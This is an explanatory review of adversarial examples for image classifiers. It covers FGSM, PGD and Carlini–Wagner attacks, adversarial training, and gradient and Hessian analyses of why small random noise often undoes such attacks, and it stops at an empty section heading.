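# Why adversarial examples are unstable: gradient and Hessian analyses of their sensitivity to small perturbations

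## What an adversarial example is and how it is found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Most of the research concerns photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave these inputs their name and showed a set of ordinary pictures that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled "ostrich" after changes too faint to notice. Later work found that many adversarial examples are themselves unstable, and adding a little random noise often restores the correct label. Two quantities from calculus help explain why. The gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels measures how steeply the output changes as the image changes, and the Hessian measures how fast that steepness changes.

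### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a list of scores. The input has one number for each pixel and colour channel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, a common size is 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528 dimensions. The output is one score per class, the logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

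p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero.

A network with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might give a photograph of a cat the logits 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. Suppose a small change to the pixels moves the logits to 1.9, 2.1 and 0. The probabilities are now 0.42, 0.52 and 0.06, the loss is 0.86, and the network predicts "dog". The margin, which is the logit of the adversarial class minus the logit of the original class, has risen from −2 to +0.2. It crossed zero at a point on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

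Most attacks keep the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's pixels, called the input gradient. They then change the pixels to increase the loss. Training uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the weights, which it adjusts to reduce the loss.

### Measuring the size of a change

There are two common ways to measure how slight a change is. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both and acknowledge that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

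Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a standard choice for CIFAR-10, therefore lets an attack raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by at most 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the full range. An attack that changes every value by the maximum moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

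### Three attacks and where they stop

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because many tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. This effect grows with n, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the score moves by about 0.96. If the signs are chosen at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.017. In their view,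 deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same reasoning to apply. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. FGSM stops after one step, whether or not the label has changed.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the allowed distance of the image, take a small step along the sign of the input gradient, and project the result back if it exceeds the limit. They then repeat the process with a new gradient. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, they took 20 steps of two pixel levels each, under a limit of eight. The loss rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps, and runs from 100,000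 random starting points around the same image reached very similar final losses. Because PGD maximises the loss and doesn't penalise distance within the limit, it keeps moving an image after it crosses the decision boundary, towards greater confidence in the wrong label.

Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) turns the problem round and looks for the shortest change that works. In its ℓ2 form, with δ for the change and t for the class the attacker wants, it minimises

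‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

The first term is the squared length of the change. The second is a penalty equal to the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of t. With κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used for their attacks, the penalty falls to zero when the two scores are equal and stays at zero as t's score rises further. Beyond that point only the length term has a gradient, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original. An outer search looks for the smallest penalty weight c that still produces the wrong label. The resulting image is barely across the decision boundary. Against Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the mean ℓ2 distance for the easiest wrong class was 0.32. Changing about 6,700 of the image's 268,203 values by one level each would give the same distance.

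C&W, like the original method of Szegedy and colleagues, is a minimum-norm attack, which seeks the smallest change that alters the label. PGD is a maximum-loss attack, which fixes the size of the change and raises the loss as far as it can. In the example of the cat, C&W would try to reduce the margin of +0.2 towards zero, and PGD would push it as high as the limit allowed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that C&W typically leaves examples abnormally close to the boundary, that PGD typically leaves examples with abnormally high confidence, and that neither kind resembles a natural (unaltered) image from the data set.

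The same algorithm can be used for different kinds of attack, though. To compare FGSM with their own method, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM succeeded, which turns a one-step method into a kind of minimum-norm attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise tuned PGD to keep its images close to the originals. When two papers report different results on how fragile "PGD examples" are, the kind of attack each one used is one of the first things to check.

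### Attackers, and training against them

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker knows neither. They may query the model for its scores or only its labels, or build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Knowing the weights makes an attack much more effective. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their hardened CIFAR-10 networks with seven-step PGD and cut its accuracy to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial images made on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on those made on a copy with ordinary training.

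Dziedzic and Krishnan use "non-adaptive" for an attacker who assumes that the model has no defence, and "adaptive" for one who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. Testing against non-adaptive attackers makes defences look stronger than they are. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined by fitting their attacks more carefully to each one, even though the inventors of nearly all of these defences had already done some adaptive evaluation.

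Adversarial training is the main defence that recurs in this field. At each training step, the procedure attacks the current network, replaces the natural images in the batch with the resulting adversarial examples, and updates the weights to lower the loss on those. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over allowed changes:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

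PGD approximately solves the inner problem. The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on them, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD when ε was large. Their own PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on natural images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on natural images.

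Researchers now compare such models on a public leaderboard, RobustBench, using a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The set includes refined versions of PGD, as well as Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) relies on both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255.

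### Two kinds of sensitivity

Neural networks are sensitive to small changes in natural images only when the changes are chosen rather than random. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and found, for one of them, adversarial changes with an average standard deviation of 0.062 per pixel that produced an error rate of 100%. Stronger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, left the error below 3%, against about 2% with no noise. With noise at a standard deviation of 1, when the digits were hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

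Geometry explains much of this. In d dimensions, a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along any fixed direction, including the one that leads straight to the decision boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) therefore proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, if the boundary is nearly flat, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at the sizes given above. The same geometry explains why training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with ±ε added at random to each pixel, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples.

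Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes on larger networks. They successfully attacked 94.2% of the ImageNet images given to a ResNet50. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. For only 2.5% of the images did at least one random change alter the network's label. In the same test on CIFAR-10, with networks that each separated two classes, the figure was about 41%.

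The CIFAR-10 figure is far higher than a flat boundary would allow. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a random point within radius R of the image falls on the far side with probability at most ½(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2). For R = 10r and d = 3,072, that is about one in ten million, so 2,000 random tries should almost never produce such a point. Either the boundaries near these images curve, or the attack did not find the shortest path to the boundary and so overestimated r. Overestimating r by a factor of two would raise the bound to about one in a hundred, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct. The flat-boundary model correctly explains why natural images tolerate random perturbations, but it predicts poorly how much they tolerate.

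Dziedzic and Krishnan found that small random changes often return adversarial examples to their original label, at strengths that natural images withstand. The attack works because many small aligned changes add up, but random changes are not aligned, so the same mechanism cannot explain why noise undoes the attack. Some adversarial examples are more stable. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the FGSM direction outwards from an MNIST digit and saw the wrong label persist over a wide range of ε, which suggests that stability depends heavily on where the attack stops.

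An adversarial example is a point in the same space as natural images, and the same function labels it. If the boundary near it were flat, the √d argument would apply to its wrong label just as it does to the right label of a natural image, and noise would have to be dozens of times longer than the distance back to the boundary before it affected the label. Where weak noise restores the right label, that distance must be extremely small, or the boundary must curve near the point, or both.

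## How gradients and Hessians measure sensitivity

Derivatives at the adversarial example itself offer a way to check for both a short distance and a curved boundary. Let f be one output of the network, such as the loss or the probability of one class, and let η be a small change to the image x. The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the output after the change:

f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + gᵀη + ½ ηᵀHη

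Here g is the input gradient, with one slope for each pixel value. The term gᵀη multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results, which would give the exact change in f if the slopes stayed constant. Entry (i, j) of the Hessian H is the rate at which pixel i's slope changes as pixel j changes, and ½ηᵀHη corrects the estimate for these changes in slope. Along an eigenvector of H, f curves upwards if the eigenvalue is positive and downwards if it is negative.

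Dziedzic and Krishnan reduce each term to one number. Write δ for the Euclidean length of η. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gᵀη is at most δ‖g‖, with equality when η points along the gradient. By the definition of the largest eigenvalue λ_max, ηᵀHη is at most δ²λ_max. With M1 = ‖g‖ and M2 = λ_max, the rise in f is therefore at most

δM1 + ½δ²M2

plus whatever the higher-order terms contribute. Larger values of M1 and M2 leave more room for a small change to alter the prediction, and Dziedzic and Krishnan found signs of such instability at the adversarial examples that certain attacks produce.

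For example, a two-pixel image might have g = (0.6, 0.8) and a Hessian with eigenvalues of 20 along the first pixel and −4 along the second. Then M1 is 1 and M2 is 20, so the bound for a change of length 0.1 is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The two terms are equal at this length, which is 2M1/M2. The gradient term is larger for shorter changes, and the curvature term is larger for longer ones.

### What the bound leaves out

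In the two-pixel example, no change of length 0.1 raises the expansion by more than about 0.17. The bound of 0.2 cannot be reached because the gradient and the top eigenvector point in different directions, and a single change cannot align with both. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that the cosine of the angle between these two directions averaged 0.43 for the loss of a CIFAR-10 network, and rose to 0.90 after some extra training on adversarial examples. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would typically give about 0.02. The bound is therefore loose for ordinary networks, but much tighter than it would be if the directions were unrelated.

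M2 limits how far f can rise, but how far it can fall depends on the most negative eigenvalue. In the example, f can fall by at most 0.1 + ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.12. The fall matters because Dziedzic and Krishnan define f as the network's confidence in one class, and if that class is the current label, the label changes only when f falls. The largest absolute eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, limits both rises and falls. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the spectral radius to study attributions, which are maps of the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

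The expansion also uses derivatives only at x, so the true change can exceed the bound if the curvature grows between x and x + η. A strict bound would replace M2 with the largest Hessian eigenvalue anywhere on the line between those two points, which is much harder to compute.

### Which output, and which label

The choice of f can change M1 and M2 by several orders of magnitude. Suppose there are only two classes, and the margin m (the adversarial logit minus the original one) rises at a constant rate of 1 along some direction, so it has no curvature. The table gives the gradient size and curvature of three other outputs of the same network.

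| Output f | Confident in original label (m = −10) | On the boundary (m = 0) | Confident in adversarial label (m = +10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for the original label | 0.00005; 0.00005 | 0.5; 0.25 | 1.0; 0.00005 |
| Loss for the adversarial label | 1.0; 0.00005 | 0.5; 0.25 | 0.00005; 0.00005 |
| Probability of the original label | 0.00005; −0.00005 | 0.25; 0 | 0.00005; 0.00005 |

All of this variation comes from the softmax function, which flattens when the network is confident. The loss curves most at the boundary, where the probability has zero curvature. At a confident adversarial example, the gradient of the loss is tiny for the adversarial label and large for the original label. Saying that an adversarial example has a "large gradient" is therefore incomplete without specifying the output and the label. Dziedzic and Krishnan develop their theory for a class confidence but measure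 gradients of the loss, reporting them separately for the original and adversarial classes.

The loss gradient can also be small even when a decision boundary is nearby. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained a small CIFAR-10 network until it labelled every training image correctly. Its input gradients had a length of 0.05 on training images and 23.55 on test images. FGSM with ε = 0.02 still cut its accuracy on the training images from 100% to 49%. The network was so confident on these images that the loss was almost flat around them, but about half of them were close enough to the boundary for the perturbation to push them across.

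The gradient of the margin m does not depend on the softmax. To first order, the distance from a point to the boundary is |m| / ‖∇m‖, where |m| measures the network's confidence and ‖∇m‖ measures how fast that confidence can fall as the input changes.

### Random noise and the worst case

M1 and M2 describe the worst direction, and random noise almost never points in that direction. Suppose the noise η changes each pixel by an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In d dimensions, η has a typical length of σ√d, and the gradient term gᵀη has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g‖. A change of the same length along the gradient would make this term σ√d‖g‖, which is √d times that standard deviation. Fawzi and colleagues derived the same factor for a nearly flat boundary.

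With σ = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 1.66. If ‖g‖ is 1, the gradient term moves f up or down by about 0.03, compared with 1.66 for a worst-case perturbation of the same length.

Unlike the gradient term, the curvature term generally has a non-zero average under noise. This average is ½σ² · trace(H), where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, while a worst-case change of the same length would give ½σ²d · λ_max. If all the eigenvalues were equal, these two values would be the same. If only one were non-zero, the worst case would be d times larger, a factor of 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found only a few large eigenvalues around CIFAR-10 images, so real networks are much closer to the second case.

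The gradient term raises f in half of all noise draws and lowers it in the other half, but curvature can shift f on average. A positive Hessian trace raises the average, and this increase matches the typical size of the gradient term when σ · trace(H) = 2‖g‖. With ‖g‖ = 1 and σ = 0.03, the trace would have to be about 67. If f is the loss for the adversarial label, the increase pushes the image away from that label on average.

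### What noise tests reveal about the boundary

Noise and attacks change an image in such different directions that a classifier can withstand one but not the other. Sutton and colleagues call a classifier deterministically stable at a point if no change up to a given length alters the label, and probabilistically stable if a random change of that length is unlikely to alter it. In their CIFAR-10 tests, 2,000 random changes up to twice as long as the adversarial one altered the label for only 0.17% of the successfully attacked test images, and changes up to five times as long did so for 2.57%. Nearly all these images would have passed a noise test despite having an adversarial example nearby.

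Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, nevertheless estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, Gaussian noise crosses it whenever the component of the noise towards the boundary exceeds r. That component has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so

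r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes a 1% error rate, the decision boundary is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, this noise has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of an image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the two measurements were close to what a flat boundary would give. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not follow this pattern, because it resisted small adversarial changes but did no better than usual on noisy images.

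An individual image can also have errors closer to it than its error rate in noise suggests. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network labeled the image "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time under noise with σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at a distance of 0.024.

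These results are compatible with those of Sutton and colleagues, whose noise was at most ten times the adversarial length. If the boundary is flat, a 1% error rate requires noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10, and about 167 times as long for a 224 × 224 image. Sutton and colleagues did see a high failure rate on CIFAR-10 at ten times the adversarial length. If boundaries around natural images are close to flat, as the fit found by Ford and colleagues suggests, the likelier explanation is that the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. The two groups used different networks, however, so this is only suggestive.

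The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any boundary shape, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, provided μ is below one half. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate on the noisy copies, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Errors are as far away as the theorem allows when the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and found that five networks were already close to the limit. Networks this close to the limit can move errors only slightly farther from noisy images unless they also make fewer errors in noise.

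If an adversarial example lies a distance r beyond a flat boundary, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves it back across with probability Φ(−r/σ), which approaches one half as r shrinks but never exceeds it. Dziedzic and Krishnan's random and deterministic perturbations raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples from 0% to about 85%, which could not happen with a single flat boundary at any distance. Most of the space around those examples, at the distance the noise reaches, must have the original label, so the boundary has to bend around them.

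Based on their theorems, Sutton and colleagues instead expected that random noise would be very unlikely to restore an attacked image's correct label. Their reasoning fits examples that lie well beyond a nearly flat boundary. They also analysed a model in which two classes fill facing half-balls. The chance that noise changes a label shrinks exponentially with dimension if there is a gap between the half-balls, but stays above a fixed positive value if there is none. C&W with κ = 0 minimises the distance from the original image, so its examples end up barely across the boundary, much more like those in the model without a gap.

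### Computing an input Hessian

The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries. For a 224 × 224 colour image it has about 22.7 billion. Researchers avoid writing it out and instead compute its product with a chosen direction z. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the product from the gradients at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ (∇f(x + hz) − ∇f(x)) / h

where h is a small step. Automatic differentiation gives an exact product instead. The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with z, and differentiates the resulting number again. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, uses this method on the inputs of CIFAR networks to study poisoned training data. The same method works for weights, and *Hessian Surgery* (2026) applies it to a ResNet-50 with about 23 million of them, at a cost of two backward passes per product.

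Power iteration uses these products to find the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random direction, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value soon dominates. If the next largest eigenvalue is half that size, its component shrinks about a thousandfold relative to the dominant one in ten rounds. Yao and colleagues continued until the relative error was below one in ten thousand. The eigenvalue found this way equals M2 only if it is positive.

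The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same Hessian-vector products by keeping the earlier directions. Each step multiplies the newest direction by H, subtracts the parts along that direction and the one before it, and rescales the remainder to get the next direction. The coefficients from k steps form a small k × k matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the highest and lowest eigenvalues of H. Granziol runs ten steps in 3,072 dimensions. He averages the Hessian over a data set, which suits a search for a trigger pattern that many poisoned images share, but measuring the fragility of one adversarial example requires the Hessian at that example.

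The average effect of noise depends on the trace of the Hessian H, which can be estimated well using random directions z. If each entry of z is +1 or −1 at random, the average of zᵀHz is exactly the trace, because the products of different entries average to zero. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses 100 such directions to estimate the trace for a network's weights.

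Testing random directions is a poor way to find the largest eigenvalue, for the same reason that noise is a poor attack. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a related matrix, the input Fisher information matrix F. For a small change η, ½ηᵀFη approximates how far the whole set of class probabilities moves, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The chance that a random direction lines up with the top eigenvector of F falls exponentially with the dimension, so they use a much smaller matrix, with one row and one column per class, that has the same largest eigenvalue.

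### Why the step size matters in a ReLU network

Many image networks are built from weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. The Hessian does not exist at points where a unit switches, because the gradient jumps there. These points form surfaces with no volume, so the logits have zero Hessian almost everywhere.

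The loss still has curvature, because softmax and the logarithm bend the logits. Yao and colleagues show that its input Hessian is

H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

where J holds the input gradients of the logits, one row per class, and p is the list of class probabilities. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and it has at most as many non-zero ones as there are classes. For CIFAR-10 that means at most ten out of 3,072. The label does not appear in the formula, which is why the two losses in the table have the same curvature. For such a network H is also identical to the Fisher matrix that Zhang and colleagues use.

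An exact Hessian of a ReLU network captures the bending from softmax but misses all the bending from units switching on and off. The missing part can matter a great deal, because the boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal, and softmax doesn't affect its shape. The boundary is flat within any region where no unit switches, so it can bend around an adversarial example only where it crosses from one such region into another.

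Finite differences can detect this bending, but the result depends on the step size. Suppose the slope of a logit jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The measured curvature is zero if the step stops short of the jump and 1/h if a step of length h crosses it, so halving the step doubles the measured curvature as long as the step still crosses the jump. A step long enough to cross many small jumps gives a steadier result, which is the average rate of change of the slope over that distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step for this reason, arguing that an infinitesimal one might pick up very local variations irrelevant to attacks.

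One study that trained networks to have low curvature raised the step size h to 1.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, along a unit vector. This step moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 0.006 on the 0–1 scale. Noise with σ = 0.03 typically moves it about 280 times as far, so curvature measured over the shorter distance may be a poor guide to how the network behaves over the longer one. Eigenvalues from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar step sizes.

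## What has been measured at adversarial examples

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared adversarial examples with natural images by their response to noise, their input gradients, and the largest eigenvalues of their input Hessians. The adversarial examples looked less stable on all three measures. Other researchers have since covered parts of attacked images, recorded how individual neurons respond to noise, and measured how sharply the decision boundary bends. Most of their results also suggest that adversarial examples are less stable, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the attack and the method of measurement.

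### Six ways to disturb an attacked image

For the noise tests, Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked two image networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 test images and ResNet-50 on ImageNet validation images. They used PGD with 40 steps and C&W with 100, and tuned both to keep the changes to the images small. The attacks were untargeted and were not designed to get around any defence. The attacks reduced accuracy to zero, from 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 76.13% on ImageNet.

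Each attacked image then went through one of six distortions before the network saw it. Three of these add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian, uniform or Laplace distribution. The other three are forms of compression and involve no randomness:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each value to a coarser scale. With four bits, only 16 levels remain out of 256.
- Frequency compression rewrites the image as a sum of waves and discards the highest frequencies, which carry the finest detail.
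- Compression by singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks the image into a sum of simple patterns and keeps the strongest.

At its best setting, each distortion restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, which is about nine tenths of the accuracy before the attack in both cases. The strength of the distortion mattered much more than its type. When Dziedzic and Krishnan plotted accuracy against the Euclidean size of the distortion, the six curves were very similar and peaked at about the same size, although the individual pixel changes had very different distributions.

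Recovery can't depend on removing the fine pattern the attack added, because random noise worked about as well as compression. Compression might work by erasing that pattern, but noise only adds a second change on top of it.

The network still labels most natural images correctly after distortions of this kind, but its accuracy falls as the distortion grows. Uniform noise of at most 0.03 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images only to 92.59%, while a limit of 0.07 lowered it to 85.2% and a limit of 0.1 to 70.67%. Accuracy was 91.9% after rounding to four bits and 91.6% after discarding half of the frequency content. Dziedzic and Krishnan treat these losses as a limit on how many attacked images a distortion can recover, since a distortion strong enough to make the network mislabel natural images will also spoil some attacked ones.

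In another test, the network classified many noisy copies of each of 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, and the most frequent prediction was taken as its answer. Sixteen copies per image improved accuracy fairly strongly. With 128 copies and the best noise level, accuracy came within three percentage points of the network's usual 93.5%. For about nine images in ten, the original label was the most common prediction among the noisy copies, which would not happen if the decision boundary were flat.

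### The recovery window

Dziedzic and Krishnan took an ImageNet picture that the C&W attack had altered, added Gaussian noise of increasing strength, and classified 100 noisy copies at each level. The network still predicted the adversarial class when the noise was weak. As the noise grew, it predicted the original class, and then various other classes once the noise was strong enough to ruin the picture. The range of noise strengths that brings back the original class is the recovery window.

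They repeated the test with stronger attacks on the same picture, which left the adversarial example farther from the original. The window of noise levels that undid the attack was fairly wide for the closest example, narrowed as the distance grew, and eventually disappeared, so attackers can defeat noise by using a stronger attack. The upper end of the window should depend mainly on how much noise the picture itself can tolerate. A stronger attack would then narrow the window mainly by raising its lower end, because the example lies deeper in the adversarial class and needs more noise to leave it.

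This demonstration follows a single picture, but the rise and fall of accuracy across whole data sets fits the same pattern. A smaller experiment on electrocardiograms (electrical recordings of heartbeats) fits it too. In that experiment, C&W examples had a recovery window at ℓ2 distortions between 0.7 and 1.6.

The high recovery rates apply to attacks that stay close to the original image, as both attacks did here. An ordinary maximum-loss attack could produce examples with a much narrower window, or no window at all.

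### Gradients for each label

Dziedzic and Krishnan took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, kept those the network labelled correctly, and computed the length of the loss gradient for each of the ten labels. For 99% of these images, the predicted class had the shortest gradient. They then attacked the same images with C&W at κ = 0. The predicted class was now the adversarial one, and it had the shortest gradient for only 1% of the images. The shortest gradient belonged to a different class more often when the attack had changed the image less.

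The original class did not usually become the class with the shortest gradient. In a separate comparison, the gradients for the original and adversarial classes were both longer than the gradient for a randomly chosen class, so the shortest gradient probably belonged to one of the other eight classes. Targeted attacks produced shorter gradients for the adversarial class than untargeted attacks, and noise restored the original class for fewer of their images.

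Dziedzic and Krishnan also tracked the gradients while adding Gaussian noise to 1,000 C&W examples. The gradient for the adversarial class grew longer and the one for the original class grew shorter. Most of the images returned to their original label early in this process. With much more noise, the predictions became random and the two lengths converged. On 1,000 natural images from ImageNet, by contrast, the gradient for the correct class grew steadily longer as the noise increased.

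These results are largely a restatement of the network's confidence. Suppose that two classes share nearly all the probability, and that p is the probability of one of them. The gradient of the loss for that label then has length

(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖

where m is the margin between the two classes. If a network gives a natural image's label a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that label is only a hundredth as long as the gradient of the margin. Softmax therefore makes the 99% result almost inevitable for confident predictions. On the boundary, where both probabilities are one half, the two gradients have equal length, and neither is close to zero.

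The 1% result is good evidence that C&W produces low-confidence images close to the boundary, but it does not show that the margin changes faster at those images than at natural ones. Testing that would require comparing ‖∇m‖ at adversarial and natural images.

If low confidence explains the long gradients, then a more confident attack should shorten them. In C&W, the setting κ makes the attack continue until the adversarial logit leads by a chosen amount. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried values of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000, but their account of the results is hard to follow. They describe the gradient for the adversarial class as very short at κ = 0, but also as shorter at higher settings. They expected the highest setting to give the most confident predictions and call the results "not consistent". Confidence was highest on average at about 1,000, yet a setting of about 10 brought it to almost 100%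 when the attack was very strong. The formula above is consistent with shorter gradients at higher settings, but with a very short gradient at κ = 0 only if the margin changed slowly there.

### Hessian eigenvalues

The Hessian results come from 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and one network, ResNet-18. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is M2 in the bound on the change in the output, was on average about ten times as high at the adversarial examples as at the natural images. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that predictions at adversarial examples are less stable and that random noise can easily change them.

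A rise of this size could come from softmax alone. They extended the analysis of Yao and colleagues, whose exact derivatives capture only the softmax part of the curvature in a ReLU network. With two competing classes, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is then

p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖²

The first factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.025 at p = 0.974, so moving an image from 97% confidence to the boundary would multiply the eigenvalue by ten even if the margin's slope stayed the same.

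This kind of curvature also cannot explain why noise favours the original label. The losses for the two labels have the same Hessian in such a network, so to second order noise raises both by the same average amount. The tenfold difference is a sign that the adversarial example is close to the boundary, but it is weak evidence that the boundary bends around the example, which is needed to explain the recovery rates.

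The average may also hide large differences between images, and the ratio may differ for other architectures or larger images. Dziedzic and Krishnan did not repeat the Hessian test on ImageNet.

Some evidence on ImageNet comes from research on label-only attacks, which use only the model's predicted label. To find its starting point, such an attack picks a direction, moves along it until the label changes, and then searches back towards the original image for the point where the change happens. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, computed the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian at these starting points on ResNet-50 for eight ways of choosing the direction, including random noise and a picture from another class.

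| Starting direction | Mean largest eigenvalue | Mean ℓ2 distance from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the image's own frequencies | 68,502 | 28.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 58,736 | 49.4 |
| Picture from another class | 57,873 | 55.2 |
| All values raised equally (ADBA, an earlier attack) | 39,408 | 114.9 |
| RayS, another earlier attack | 58,167 | 147.8 |

The eigenvalues are high at every point measured and differ by less than a factor of two, while the distances differ by a factor of five. High curvature is therefore not confined to boundary points close to a natural image. Liu and colleagues give no eigenvalue for the natural images, so their figures are consistent with a tenfold difference but don't confirm it. These points are also much farther from the original images than typical C&W examples are.

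### The surface around natural images

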